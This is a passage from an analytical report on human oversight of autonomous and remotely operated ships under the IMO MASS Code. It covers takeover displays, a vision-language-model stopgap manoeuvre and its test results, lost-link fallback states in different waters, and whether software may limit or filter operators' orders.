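### Showing the intended manoeuvre and the reasons for it

If a ship starts turning without explanation, the operator cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ferry or malfunctioning. The Code calls for transparent, explainable software with timely indicators of what it is doing. Porathe proposes a control screen of this kind for a small ferry in Trondheim. One column lists the steps of the crossing and the estimated time for each. When another boat approaches, a solid green line shows the course the software has chosen. Dashed green lines show other courses that comply with COLREG, and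 yellow and red lines show courses that do not. The operator can click another line to change the course.

The chosen line also has a certainty score of 98. Such a score is useful only if the software is right about 98% of the time when it displays that number. Otherwise, it mainly encourages the operator to agree.

Too much explanation can also slow an operator down. Based on a review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues propose a system that would estimate the operator's mental state and adjust what it explains and when. The measures they collected for assessing operators include brain activity and behaviour. The system might then give an overloaded operator a simpler display. However, a changing display may be harder to learn, and an operator under pressure may look for information that is no longer there.

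Decision support helped in the 32-person experiment. However, the officers in Storfjorden often misjudged manoeuvres that they could see on a chart, so knowing what a ship will do is not enough for an operator to judge whether it should do it.

### Panoramic views and sound

COLREG requires a lookout by hearing as well as sight. A forward camera cannot show a ship overtaking from astern, and an operator in a silent control room will not hear a fog signal. SOLAS requires a sound reception system on ships with a fully enclosed bridge, unless the authorities decide otherwise. A remote station could use several microphones to reproduce both the sound and direction of a horn. The Code calls for sufficient and accurate information at the station but does not specify a panoramic view or sound.

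Christensen and colleagues had five people take control of their research vessel from a station with a wide camera view and a map on a separate screen. Participants who watched one screen tended to miss details on the other. The participants asked for the hazard, its distance and a recommended route to appear in the camera picture. Christensen and colleagues also recommend brief audio prompts.

These are sensible improvements, but the trial did not compare the station with one that had a narrower view or no sound, so it cannot show how much time either feature saves.

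### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator gets ready

The same five runs also tested a way to keep the vessel safe during the takeover. Once an alert has come in, a vision-language model chooses one short manoeuvre for the vessel to follow until the operator takes control or the alert clears. It works as follows:

1. A forward camera takes one picture, and a separate program marks which parts of it are water.
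2. The system draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel. It discards any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of something that is not water.
3. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths and numbers them. The number 0 means holding position.
4. The model receives the picture with the numbered paths, but no radar or chart. Its instructions are to be cautious and prefer 0 if uncertain.
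5. The model returns a number and three short descriptions of what is visible, why it matters and what to do.
6. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot. The voyage plan does not change.

If the model returns no valid answer or no safe path remains, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator. The 40-pixel margin is weakest near the vessel, where it matters most, because 40 pixels represent a shorter distance there than farther away.

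### How the joystick overrides the model

The operator can use the joystick at any time. The system combines the two sets of orders:

combined order = (1 − α) × software's order + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's order

When the operator moves the joystick, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. The joystick therefore has half its normal effect immediately and its full effect at the end of the transition, when the software has none.

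This makes the transfer smooth, but the operator does not get full control immediately. If the software orders full ahead and the operator orders an equally strong push astern, the vessel at first still gets half the forward push. The two orders cancel out a third of the way through the transition, and the vessel gets push astern only after that. This delay hardly matters at one knot, but on a faster ship an authority might reasonably ask whether the transfer meets the Code's requirement for immediate control.

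As the formulas are written, control gradually returns to the autonomous software if the joystick stays near neutral for long enough. This helps if the link fails, but an operator who releases the joystick to let the vessel drift could give up control by accident.

### What the tests of the model found

Christensen and colleagues first tested 21 combinations of models and settings on 40 harbour scenes. Ten scenes showed a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning or instruction sign. They used an AI image editor to add the fires and signs to real pictures.

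Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with answers written by people. The best overall score was 0.87. The best score was 0.99 for fires but only 0.62 for the diver's flag, and the model that scored 0.62 took more than a minute. Some models recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard. An operator could easily take such advice as evidence that the model had identified it.

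At least 11 people then marked the acceptable paths and the best path in each scene. The table shows how often each method's choice matched their combined judgement, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Acceptable path | One of the best paths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model setting | 68% (52–80) | 48% (33–63) | 16 s |
| Best setting under 10 seconds | 60% (45–74) | 40% (26–55) | 7 s |
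| Always hold position | 45% (31–60) | 38% (24–53) | almost 0 |
| Always go furthest to starboard | 50% (35–65) | 13% (5–26) | almost 0 |

The model results use the majority of three answers, but the vessel used only one in the live runs. The best setting did better than the simple rules, but their intervals overlap. Its score is probably also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked it as the best of 21 settings on the same scenes. Its choice still fell outside the acceptable paths in 13 of the 40 scenes. One fast model described the scenes almost as well as the best one but scored the same as always holding position, so describing a danger appears to be easier than choosing a path around it.

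In a simulation of the ten fires, the best setting left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute. The results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Keeping the original course brought the vessel 4.3 metres closer. The simulation started when the vessel began to move, so it excluded the model's response time.

In the live runs, the researchers raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. All five participants then took control and brought the vessel safely to a dock, although three had never driven a boat. But several did not fully understand whether the software was acting or only making a suggestion, and they found the text too long to read during a takeover.

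The tests show that the whole sequence can work on a five-metre vessel in a sheltered harbour, but not that it gives an operator useful extra time. The model's thirty-second response time is longer than some participants in the Trondheim experiment had for the entire takeover. The method also assumes that the vessel is at rest when the alert comes. A container ship at 12 knots would travel 185 metres before the model answered, and most large ships cannot simply hold position or turn sharply onto a new path. Newer models may well be faster and better at recognising hazards, but they could not detect anything behind a forward-facing camera.

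The monitor that is supposed to raise the alert raises too many false alarms. In a small test, it flagged all ten pictures with hazards, but also about 4 percent of 100 ordinary ones. It can check a picture every one or two seconds, so if its errors were independent, it would raise 72 to 144 false alarms an hour. Consecutive pictures are similar, so the errors would probably come in clusters, but the monitor would still need a much lower error rate or a rule that ignores brief alarms.

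### Training and practice

Under the Code, remote operators need additional training in remote operations and an evaluation of their knowledge and proficiency. When the company assigns them to a ship, they should also become familiar with its equipment and emergency procedures. If the ship has a crew, the crew and the remote operators should practise responding to emergencies and system failures together.

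Paragraph 9.12.2 gives remote operators an active part in validating a system in "real-case scenarios" before it receives its certificates. This could be one of the Code's most useful provisions, because operators can find confusing displays while they are still fairly cheap to change. But neither the training rules nor this paragraph sets a takeover time or a pass mark. There are no mandatory international standards for training remote operators yet, so countries have to rely on their own schemes, such as Britain's pilot framework.

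When officers renew their certificates, an authority may accept experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent to service at sea. This provision helps centres keep qualified staff, but it could worsen the loss of shiphandling skills because an officer could renew a certificate after years of mostly watching software steer. An authority could prevent this by also requiring a minimum number of hours of manual control.

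Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impossible. Steering for 15 minutes in each of 20 watches would give an operator five hours of practice a month. A company would choose quiet waters for this, so operators would still need a simulator to practise difficult encounters.

Crewed cargo ships might one day give remote operators experience at sea. Porathe points to a precedent from the end of the age of sail, when cadets still needed experience on sailing ships for their master's certificates although most trade had moved to steam. The Finnish shipowner Gustaf Erikson ran some of the last big sailing ships with paying apprentices.

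Another approach is to require less skill. Porathe doubts that operators who have lost their shiphandling skills could use fully manual controls. He suggests letting them order a heading and speed or drag points on a route, with a simple joystick for emergencies. But software has to carry out a heading order, so this may not help if the software has failed. Operators would still need some practice with direct control.

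Drills should include sensors that give wrong readings as well as sensors that stop working. A trainer could freeze the video for ten seconds, move the satellite position by 300 metres, or make the compass drift slowly, as in the experiment Chan and colleagues describe. On a real ship, the trainer should alter only the trainee's display, while a second operator who sees the correct data stands ready to take over.

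The faults used in drills should vary so that operators do not memorise the answers. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Two useful habits are comparing independent sources of position and checking who has control before looking for a mechanical fault. The second might have helped the crews of *John S. McCain* and *Manawanui*. These drills are a reasonable response to past accidents, but the accidents do not prove that the drills would work.

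### A takeover test with a pass mark

An authority could require a practical test before it certifies a centre. The test would use the centre's real control stations, connected to simulated ships, with the usual number of ships per operator and a realistic link delay. It could work like this:

1. Before the test, the company states the longest response time it expects from operators in each mode of operation. The authority checks that this is shorter than the response deadline in every scenario.
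2. The authority chooses the operators and places the events at unpredictable times during full watches. Some watches have no event.
3. Some events come with an alert and others do not. They include false sensor readings, simultaneous problems on two ships, and sound manoeuvres that the operator should leave alone.
4. The clock starts at the alert or, if there is none, when the danger first becomes visible at the station. It stops when the ship begins to respond to the operator's order.
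5. To pass an event that needs intervention, the operator must act before the deadline and keep a safe distance from other ships until the encounter is over. Afterwards, the operator must correctly state who had control and where the main danger was.
6. An unnecessary intervention counts as a failure if it creates a new danger. The authority also records harmless ones, because a large number may mean that operators do not understand the system.

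The pass mark depends on how many failures the authority will tolerate. If it wants to be 95 percent confident that operators fail less than one time in 20, it could require 59 runs without a failure. But a centre whose operators fail one time in 100 would still fail that test about 45 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 93 runs gives the same confidence, and the same centre would fail about 24 percent of the time.

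These calculations assume that the runs are independent, so the authority should test as many different operators as possible. One in 20 is a fairly lax standard, but it might be enough for a first certificate with strict limits on where the ship may sail, while unannounced drills provide the several hundred results needed for a stricter standard.

### Does better support make operators rely on it too much?

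The remedies that help an operator respond faster could also make the operator less likely to notice software errors. If a display highlights one manoeuvre and carries it out when a timer expires, the operator can agree by doing nothing, which invites overtrust. The display and the navigation software may also use the same faulty sensors, in which case their outputs will match even though both are wrong.

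Operators without support are not necessarily more careful. They did worse in the 32-person experiment, and the officers on *Royal Majesty* relied too much on a simple map. Removing useful information would not relieve boredom on watch either. But the experiment covered only two interventions per person, so it did not test the effect of months of reliable advice.

Training may reduce overreliance on automation. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Those whose aid had failed during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although not always thoroughly enough. This supports including bad recommendations in drills. The study was small and did not involve ships, and the effect could fade if the real system rarely fails.

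Decision support can help operators reason about the situation by showing clearly who has control, widening their view or warning them that two sensors disagree. A recommended manoeuvre is faster to use, but easier to accept without thinking. I would therefore provide this kind of information wherever practical and demand much stronger evidence for recommendations, including tests in which the recommendation is wrong.

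## What should the ship do when no one can take control?

Better displays and regular drills help only if an operator can reach the controls. The communications link may fail, the operator may not answer, or an intruder may have got into the remote operations centre. If nobody on board can take over either, the ship has to follow instructions that people wrote in advance.

### Lost links, unanswered alerts and false orders

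Losing the link to shore is more urgent if an operator on land was steering, because the rudder stays where the last order put it until something on board takes over. If the software was navigating while an operator watched, the ship loses its human backup but can still avoid traffic.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical accident in which a remote operator steering a crewless ship sees that it will hit another vessel unless it changes course. The link fails before the operator can send the order. The ship detects the loss and switches to autonomous operation, but it does not comply with COLREG, as the other vessel's crew expects it to, and several of them die in the collision. The cameras should have been robust enough to withstand the rain and salt build-up in this scenario.

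Switching to autonomous navigation is a good fallback only if the software is fit to navigate at that moment. So while a person steers, the software should keep running in the background and checking whether it is within its design domain. If salt has covered the cameras, the operator needs to know before the link fails.

An operator may fail to answer even though the link is working, in which case a colleague can take over. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) considered three identical crewless ships with one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore. It recommended having an off-duty operator on call in case of illness or a heavy workload, and training the engine operator to supervise navigation if the bridge operator is absent.

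A compromised centre is harder to deal with because orders keep arriving and may look genuine. Under paragraph 12.4.3 of the Code, IMO expects the breach to be detected early, in addition to the cut-off and fallback described earlier. The ship should stay in fallback until it has secure communications with a secure centre, unless someone can take control from another location. The company should not reconnect the compromised centre until it has validated the centre's security. The ship security plan should state in advance where control will go.

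An intruder might well try to cancel the fallback, so the ship has to reject every order from a compromised control centre, even orders with the right password, until someone elsewhere confirms that the centre is secure again.

Pirates could also exploit the fallback. If a ship always stops when it loses its link, they can choose where it stops by jamming the link.

### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

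Suppose the container ship from the earlier examples now sails without a crew and has both a satellite link and a mobile link. If the mobile link fails and the satellite link is good enough on its own, the ship is in a degraded state under paragraph 8.3.3 and can continue.

If both fail, the ship's next step depends on its operational envelope, which should cover connectivity. For example, if the approved envelope allows an hour without contact in open water, the ship could continue for that hour. After that, it would be outside its envelope and would have to enter a fallback state. Under paragraph 17.2.9, the company should monitor the link against stated requirements and have measures ready for disconnection, including a fallback state "when necessary".

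A company could therefore define the envelope so broadly that a lost link almost never triggered a fallback. But IMO also expects people to be able to take over at all times, which is impossible when the link is lost. An authority that took this literally would treat every complete loss of contact with a crewless ship as a reason for fallback, and the Code does not settle whether that reading is correct.

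The rule is firmer if the ship loses communication after a security incident. The ship should then enter an appropriate fallback state and be able to stay there until secure communications and control return. The ship may not be able to tell jamming from a broken antenna, so a cautious designer could require the stricter security checks before anyone regains control after any unexplained loss of communication. The ship would not have to stop every time.

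Paragraph 8.4 covers how the ship enters a fallback state, stays in it and recovers. Throughout, the ship should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment, and being in a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. For example, slowing down and holding position both need engine power, so a blackout could disable both. The ship may still be able to drop anchor if the anchor release has a separate power supply. The ship's official record should list the conditions for entering each state and any order in which the ship should try the states.

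If the link fails, the ship's alert that it has entered a fallback state will not reach the centre. The centre can still estimate what the ship is doing if both have the same timetable of fallback actions, for example "slow down after two minutes without contact, leave the traffic lane at the next exit". The operator can then warn the coastguard.

Under paragraph 8.5, contingency plans are for deviations that go beyond a fallback state. If the engine fails while the ship is holding position, the plan might be to drop the anchor, warn nearby ships and send a tug. A crewless ship should be able to deploy its emergency towing gear remotely or autonomously if there is no other quick way to do it. People ashore have to arrange the tug, so they need to start the plan even if they have lost contact with the ship.

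Many engineers call a fallback state a "minimum risk condition". A report for EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes it as a "safe(r) state", meaning safer but not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which is about road vehicles, explains that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people have agreed to accept. Under the Code, a ship should arguably stay out of places where every fallback would be intolerable, unless someone will certainly be able to take control.

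### One ship in three places

The usual fallback actions are to slow down, stop, hold position, anchor, follow a safe route or continue as planned. Riviera's *Updated Workboat Code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels* gives examples from British rules for small commercial vessels. After losing connectivity, a vessel might reduce speed, hold position with its thrusters and shut down non-essential systems, or warn others with lights and sound. The fallback must suit the conditions in which the vessel is intended to operate.

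Suppose the crewless container ship is 134 metres long and loses all contact while travelling at 12 knots, but its engine, sensors and navigation software still work.

In the open ocean, the nearest ship may be 15 miles away and the water 3,000 metres deep, which is too deep to anchor. If the ship stops, it may turn side-on to the waves and roll heavily, and most cargo ships lack the thrusters to hold position. Continuing on the approved route is reasonable for a while. If the coast is 200 miles ahead, the ship will take more than 16 hours to reach it, and longer if it slows down. But it should not reach the coast without contact, so the plan needs a point at which the ship turns away or waits at low speed, heading into the waves.

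The second place is a traffic separation lane, where all ships travel in roughly the same direction. Another ship is two miles astern at 18 knots. If the container ship keeps its speed, the other ship will catch up in 20 minutes and should overtake it safely. If the container ship stops with engines full astern and takes the 15 lengths allowed by IMO's manoeuvring standards, the other ship will reach it in about 10 minutes, and every ship behind that one will also have to go around the stopped ship. Under COLREG, ships must avoid anchoring in a lane as far as practicable. The better fallback is usually to continue with the traffic and leave at a planned exit.

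Stopping also creates a legal problem. COLREG gives special status to a ship "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of an exceptional circumstance. A ship that has lost its link but can still steer probably doesn't qualify, so it may still have to give way to others. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

If a one-knot current pushes a ship sideways in a narrow channel, the ship has to point about 5 degrees into the current to stay on its track at 12 knots, and more than 14 degrees at 4 knots. The larger angle makes the ship take up more of the channel, and the lower speed makes its rudder less effective. Once stopped, the ship drifts sideways at 31 metres a minute. If there are 100 metres between its side and the edge of the channel, it runs aground in a little over three minutes.

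Anchoring may not save the ship, because an anchored ship swings to face the current, which would put this one across the channel. With 60 metres of chain out, its stern would lie almost 200 metres downstream of the anchor, well beyond the channel's edge. Anchors also take time to hold. When the container ship *Dali* lost power near Baltimore in March 2024, its crew dropped an anchor, but the ship still hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes after the first blackout, and six people died.

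| Fallback action | Open ocean | Traffic lane | Narrow channel with cross-current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Usually safe, and gains time | Ships astern catch up sooner | Harder to stay on track |
| Stop | May roll heavily and drift | Obstructs following ships | Aground within minutes |
| Hold position | Needs suitable thrusters | Obstructs following ships | Needs strong thrusters, and blocks the channel |
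| Anchor | Too deep | Avoid as far as practicable | May swing aground |
| Follow a safe route | Plenty of room | Leave at a planned exit | Possibly none before the end |
| Continue as planned | Safe for a limited time | Often best until the exit | Often best if the position is reliable |

Continuing does well in this comparison because only the link has failed. If the ship has also lost its radar, continuing in the lane could be worse than stopping. If the ship is in the channel and its satellite position is wrong, continuing could run it aground at 12 knots.

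It is therefore safest to prepare for a lost link before the ship enters the channel. IMO expects separate connectivity requirements for different phases of a voyage. A company could require two working links at the last point where the ship can turn around, and have the ship wait outside if either link is down. It could also have a tug accompany the ship.

### Should one ship's emergency stop the others?

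Øie and colleagues recommended that when a critical event occurs on one ship, the other ships in the fleet should automatically enter a minimum risk condition. Ships should also do this if the control centre becomes unavailable, for example in a blackout. The centre should also have an emergency stop button for the whole fleet.

A fleet button that triggers every ship's automatic response would let the operator concentrate on the ship in trouble. But if that response were to stop, pressing the button because of an engine fire on one ship could leave a second obstructing a traffic lane and a third drifting in a channel. Each ship should instead choose the fallback that suits its position, which for some would mean continuing to a waiting area. The button also needs protection, because an intruder in the control centre could use it to stop every ship at once.

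Øie and colleagues also proposed a backup workstation in another location, or a portable device, that could control essential functions and put the ships into a minimum risk condition. This seems the more useful measure because it would still work if the centre were blacked out, evacuated or compromised, provided the backup doesn't share the centre's network or passwords. Their recommendations came from a two-day expert workshop and an analysis of how failures could lead to a collision, so they still need testing at sea.

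For remotely controlled functions, ABS requires that it be possible to reach a safe state after a failure, through redundant systems or other means. A crewless ship has nobody on board to take over, so the backup batteries at the shore control station, described earlier, may have to last until the ship is in a safe state.

### How long should the system wait for an answer?

The software first has to decide whether the link has really failed. The ship and the centre might exchange a short message every second to confirm they are connected. Suppose the link drops for about ten seconds 20 times a day, and for more than a minute once a week. A ship that enters fallback after five seconds without a message would do so about 20 times a day, while one that waits a minute would do so about once a week.

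A one-minute wait may be acceptable in open water if the software is navigating, but not if an operator was steering the ship towards a quay. The time limit should therefore depend on both the ship's location and the mode of operation.

If the link works but the operator doesn't answer, the waiting time has to fit between two limits:

maximum response time < waiting time < time until the fallback must begin

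A shorter wait would sometimes lead the software to act before a competent operator could be ready, while a longer one might mean the fallback no longer works.

In the earlier encounter with nine minutes to spare, an operator who needs up to three minutes to respond could have five, leaving four minutes before the ship had to turn. In the encounter with 90 seconds to spare, no waiting time is both long enough for this operator and short enough for the ship to turn in time. Either the software has to act without waiting, or the company has to keep somebody at the controls who can respond faster. If the fallback is a full stop, the longest safe wait is much shorter.

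Conventional ships already have a system for officers who do not respond. Under IMO's 2002 standard for bridge watch alarms, the officer must show signs of activity at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does not, a light flashes, and an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm alerts the master or a backup officer. If there is still no response, an alarm normally calls other crew members 90 seconds after that. A remote operations centre could similarly call a second desk, then the on-call operator, then the master. But the bridge alarm's stages take two minutes after the light flashes, so in the 90-second encounter the centre would have to call everyone at once.

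The Code has a similar provision for fires. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a secondary alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. IMO does not specify how long to wait before the secondary alarm sounds, or set a general waiting time for unanswered alerts.

The ship can also take a mild precaution while it waits, such as slowing down in open water. This gains time and is easy to reverse if the operator answers.

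### Act unless vetoed, or wait for consent?

Whether silence should count as consent, a choice that came up earlier with the 30-degree turn, depends on how likely the software is to be right and on which mistake would be worse. If *p* is the probability that the proposed action is right, acting without an answer makes sense when

*p* × harm from failing to act > (1 − *p*) × harm from acting wrongly

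Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time and proposes a turn to avoid a collision. Missing a necessary turn would do 20 units of harm, and making a needless one would do 1. The expected harm is 18 units if the ship holds its course and 0.1 if it turns, so it should turn unless somebody objects. Now suppose the ship is safely at anchor and the software proposes to resume the voyage. Waiting unnecessarily would do 1 unit of harm, and leaving too early would do 20. The expected harm is 0.9 units if the ship waits and 2 if it leaves, so it should wait for consent.

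Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the examples suggest a workable rule. The software should be allowed to reduce an immediate danger without consent, for example by avoiding a collision, but should need consent for actions that expose the ship to new danger, such as entering a channel, leaving an anchorage or ending a fallback.

The master must approve any change to the voyage plan, and a safe route away from the planned track could count as a change. Since the master may be unreachable when the ship needs such a route, the company should have the master approve escape routes along with the original plan.

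An operator cannot veto a proposal they never received, so the countdown should start only when the operator's station confirms that it has displayed the proposal, although this does not prove that anyone read it. If no confirmation arrives, the ship should treat the link as lost.

When the link is lost, neither a veto nor a consent requirement works as intended. If the software acts unless the operator vetoes, it now acts alone. If it needs the operator's consent, the ship stays on its old course, which may be the most dangerous option. Each action that needs an answer from the operator therefore needs a separate rule for when no answer is possible.

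### When the operator returns

An operator who regains contact may find the ship halfway through a fallback. The Code's rule on immediate override still applies, so an authorised operator should be able to take direct control at once. Returning the ship to its autonomous voyage is a separate decision that can wait until checks are done.

IMO expects the company to define the conditions and procedure for recovery in advance, but does not specify who may order it. The rules for road vehicles are more specific. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), fully automated vehicles in the EU may leave a minimal risk condition only after confirmation that its cause is gone. The confirmation can come from the vehicle's self-checks, an operator, or both. A remote operator must also compare the risk of staying put with the risk of moving. Even so, most of the procedure is unspecified.

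Relying on self-checks alone would be unwise for a ship, because the software may be unable to detect the fault that caused the fallback. A sensible procedure would let the master, or an operator to whom the master has given this authority, end the fallback after checking that:

1. The order comes from an authorised person at a secure station, and no other station has control.
2. The original cause has gone, and any sensor that failed agrees with an independent source.
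3. The link has been stable for a set time.
4. The engine, steering and anchor are ready for the next manoeuvre.
5. The traffic and depth of water allow the ship to leave its present position.

The third check prevents the ship from repeatedly starting and cancelling its fallback. If the link returns for 20 seconds in every minute and each return cancels the fallback, the ship might start to leave a traffic lane, turn back and start again. Other ships could not predict its course. Requiring two minutes of stable contact before cancelling the fallback would prevent this, while still allowing the operator to take the helm in an emergency.

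Sometimes the operator should let the fallback finish. If the ship is halfway out of a lane, turning back could be more dangerous than continuing to the waiting area. The display should show why the fallback began, what the ship has done since and what it will do next.

### Testing a lost link

Under the Code, a ship's test plan should cover its fallback states and its reaction to faults. Simulation can be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests. ABS surveyors already test the effects of lost and intermittent connections.

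The easiest way to test the ship's response to a lost link is to switch off the antenna in calm, empty water, but this would miss most of the problems described in this section. A harder test would cut the link during a turn, restore it briefly during the fallback, and cut it again. Another would block messages in one direction only, so that the ship still received orders but the centre received no confirmation. The operator should not know when the failure will happen.

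Testing a channel fallback in a real channel would put the ship at risk. The company could instead draw the edges of a channel on the electronic chart, in deeper water with a similar current, and keep a crew on board to take over. The ship could then cross those edges without running aground, and the test could measure how far past them it went, how long it took to detect the loss, and how closely its actual position matched the centre's estimate.

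## What limits should there be on human intervention?

A person who can take control may still give a bad order, so a designer has to decide whether the ship should carry out every order it receives. With an unrestricted override it does, while a bounded override allows the software to warn against some orders or block them.

### Why let people order anything?

People supervise autonomous ships partly because software has faults that nobody foresaw. A limit on what those people may order is also software, and its designers write it in advance for the dangers they can imagine, so it may fail in the same situations in which human intervention matters most.

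A limit on operators' orders will probably rely on the same sensors as the navigation system, so both could be wrong at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators take over 100 times. In 30 cases, the software misreads the traffic and flags 15 correct orders as dangerous. In the other 70, it reads the traffic correctly and flags 10 orders that really are dangerous. If the ship refused all 25 flagged orders, it would be wrong 15 times. A system that is right for almost the whole voyage could still be wrong in most of the cases where it overrules an operator.

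It would also be unfair to hold a master responsible for a wreck if the software had blocked an order from the master that would have prevented it.

COLREG supports this position up to a point. Under Rule 2, mariners must allow for special circumstances, including the ships' limitations, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. For example, two ships meeting head-on should normally both turn to starboard, but a master with a rock close to starboard may have to stop or turn to port. Judgement also matters when there are several ships. COLREG specifies how to manoeuvre for one other vessel but not for several at once, as *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out.

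Rule 2 allows a departure from the other rules only when it is necessary to avoid immediate danger, and a designer could also program software to use this exception. Rule 2 is therefore a good argument against any limit on human intervention that rigidly enforces the other rules, but not against every limit.

### Why limit them?

An operator may arrive late and have a less accurate picture of the traffic than the software has. Two of the needless interventions in the Storfjorden simulator, for example, brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel.

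Suppose the container ship is halfway through its 30-degree turn to starboard, which would let it pass the crossing ship at about two miles. An operator takes over, mistakes the turn for a fault, and steers 15 degrees to port of the original course. The new course would bring the ships within about 100 metres of each other, calculated from their original positions and ignoring the time the turns take. Ships longer than that would probably collide. If the container ship had held its original course, they would have passed 0.7 miles apart.

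A reversal can also mislead the other ship. Under COLREG, a change of course should be large enough for others to notice easily, so the other crew has probably seen the first turn and may have acted on it. Two ships that meet head-on pass safely if both turn to starboard. If an operator then turns one back to port, both ships are heading for the same side. The other crew has followed the rules and cannot know that a person has taken over from the software.

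Hardly anyone would defend either position without exceptions. Even a master who wants full control would not want a stranger at an unattended desk to have it. The disagreement is about orders from a qualified person who is properly in control of the ship.

### Six kinds of limit

Limits on intervention can restrict six different things. The right-hand column lists possible limits that are not in the MASS Code.

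| What the limit restricts | In the MASS Code | Proposals only |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Qualified operators; the master for voyage plan changes (16.4.1); dedicated operators in an emergency (13.4.3) | A second person's agreement to drastic orders |
| From where | A certified centre; one control location at a time | Stricter limits ashore than on the bridge |
| When | Criteria for changing the mode of operation | No takeover in the last seconds of a manoeuvre |
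| Which commands | No unapproved plan changes (16.4.1); no remote start of machinery that people are working on (24.2.7) | Altering or refusing steering and speed orders |
| For how long | No maximum, but operators need enough rest | Automatic return to the software after a set time |
| What to record | Enough to reconstruct the ship's operation | Both the operator's order and the order the ship carried out |

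In paragraph 16.4.1, IMO requires the master to check and approve the voyage plan and any changes to it. This rule covers systems for remote navigation as well as autonomous ones, so it limits people as well as software. An operator ashore who is already steering the ship still needs the master's approval to divert to another port.

The ship may, however, leave its track within preset limits to steer around a fishing boat. The Code is less clear about an avoiding turn that exceeds those limits. A sensible reading would let the operator avoid the danger first and then ask the master to approve a new route, because the operator must comply with COLREG even while the master is asleep.

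Paragraph 13.4.3, on emergency alarms, provides for dedicated operators to take control "until the emergency is over". This is better read as a guarantee of human control for at least as long as the emergency lasts than as a time limit, since it does not require operators to hand control back when the emergency ends. The provision is also hard to reconcile with letting software refuse orders, because an operator whose orders the ship can refuse is not fully in control.

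The Code's clearest case for refusing a human command is paragraph 24.2.7, which calls for measures to prevent machinery from being started remotely or autonomously while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it. For example, a technician working on a bow thruster could lock its switch off with their own padlock, so that the motor stays off even if the master orders it to start. The machinery should also restart safely once the work is finished.

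This protection means that the operator cannot use a steering pump while the technician is repairing it, even if the ship starts drifting towards rocks. The pump should still stay locked, because starting it could kill the technician. The company should plan for this by treating a locked pump as a failed one and doing the work only where the ship can manage without it.

IMO takes a similar approach to fire. It should be possible to isolate a fire-extinguishing system before anyone enters the compartment, and people on board should get a warning before and during its release. Some systems release carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone inside. Isolating the system protects people known to be there, and the warning gives anyone else a chance to get out.

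There is no comparable rule for steering. The closest is paragraph 16.4.3, under which an action to avoid a collision or grounding should not create another intolerable risk. This sets a standard for the action but does not give software the power to block a person. Other provisions weigh against such a power. Software should allow operators to perform "all required operator actions", and remote operators should be able to make all decisions necessary for safe remote operation.

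A national authority could still add limits for a particular ship. The Code lets it attach conditions to an approval. The official record for each remote operations centre has a section for operational limitations, including those that concern the "human element", and the ship's record has space for the conditions under which control may pass to each centre. An authority could use these provisions to set stricter limits for a shore operator than for an officer on the bridge, who can see the ship's surroundings directly.

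Two of the proposals in the table seem unwise. Locking out takeovers during the last seconds of a manoeuvre would prevent some panicked reversals, but it would also stop an officer from intervening after seeing that the software is turning the wrong way, and it would conflict with the Code's rule on immediate override. A timer that returned control to the software could do so in the middle of a turn.

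Under the Code, a centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage. If software can change an order, the log should contain the original order, the changed one and the reason for the change. Otherwise, investigators might find a rudder movement that nobody seems to have ordered.

### Warn, ask for confirmation or refuse

Software can object to an order with three degrees of force.

The ship can carry out the order at once and warn the operator what is likely to happen. This preserves the operator's authority, but the warning is useless if the operator is too busy to read it.

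When a ship requests confirmation of an order, it waits until the operator repeats the order or presses a button. If this takes three seconds, a ship at 12 knots travels about 19 metres. The delay rarely matters in open water, but frequent requests might, because people who have to confirm dozens of harmless orders on every watch will learn to press the button without reading. The ship should therefore request confirmation only for rare and serious orders.

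If the software refuses an order, it must do something else. A road vehicle may be able to brake to a halt, but a large ship keeps moving for a long time. The ship's software may keep the previous rudder angle, stop the engine or choose a different course, and each of these has its own risks.

A gentler form of refusal is for the system to blend the operator's orders with its own, as Christensen and colleagues' joystick does during a takeover. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) contrasts blending with stopping an operator's unsafe command. But an operator who gets half the rudder they asked for may think that the steering is failing. The crew of *Manawanui* made a similar mistake when the autopilot was controlling their thrusters.

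### The mathematics of a safety filter

A safety filter is a program that sits between the operator's controls and the rudder and engine. It passes safe orders through unchanged and replaces an unsafe order with the closest safe one. If *u*_op is the operator's order, the ship carries out the order *u* that solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_op‖², subject to the predicted path staying in the safe set

Here *u* contains the thrust and rudder settings, and ‖*u* − *u*_op‖² measures how far they are from what the operator wanted. The safe set contains every state the designer accepts, for example every position at least 500 metres from another ship.

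There are two main ways to check the path. Paine and colleagues use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the vessel is safe and zero at the limit. For two vessels a distance *d* apart, with a safety radius *r*,

*h* = *d*² − *r*²

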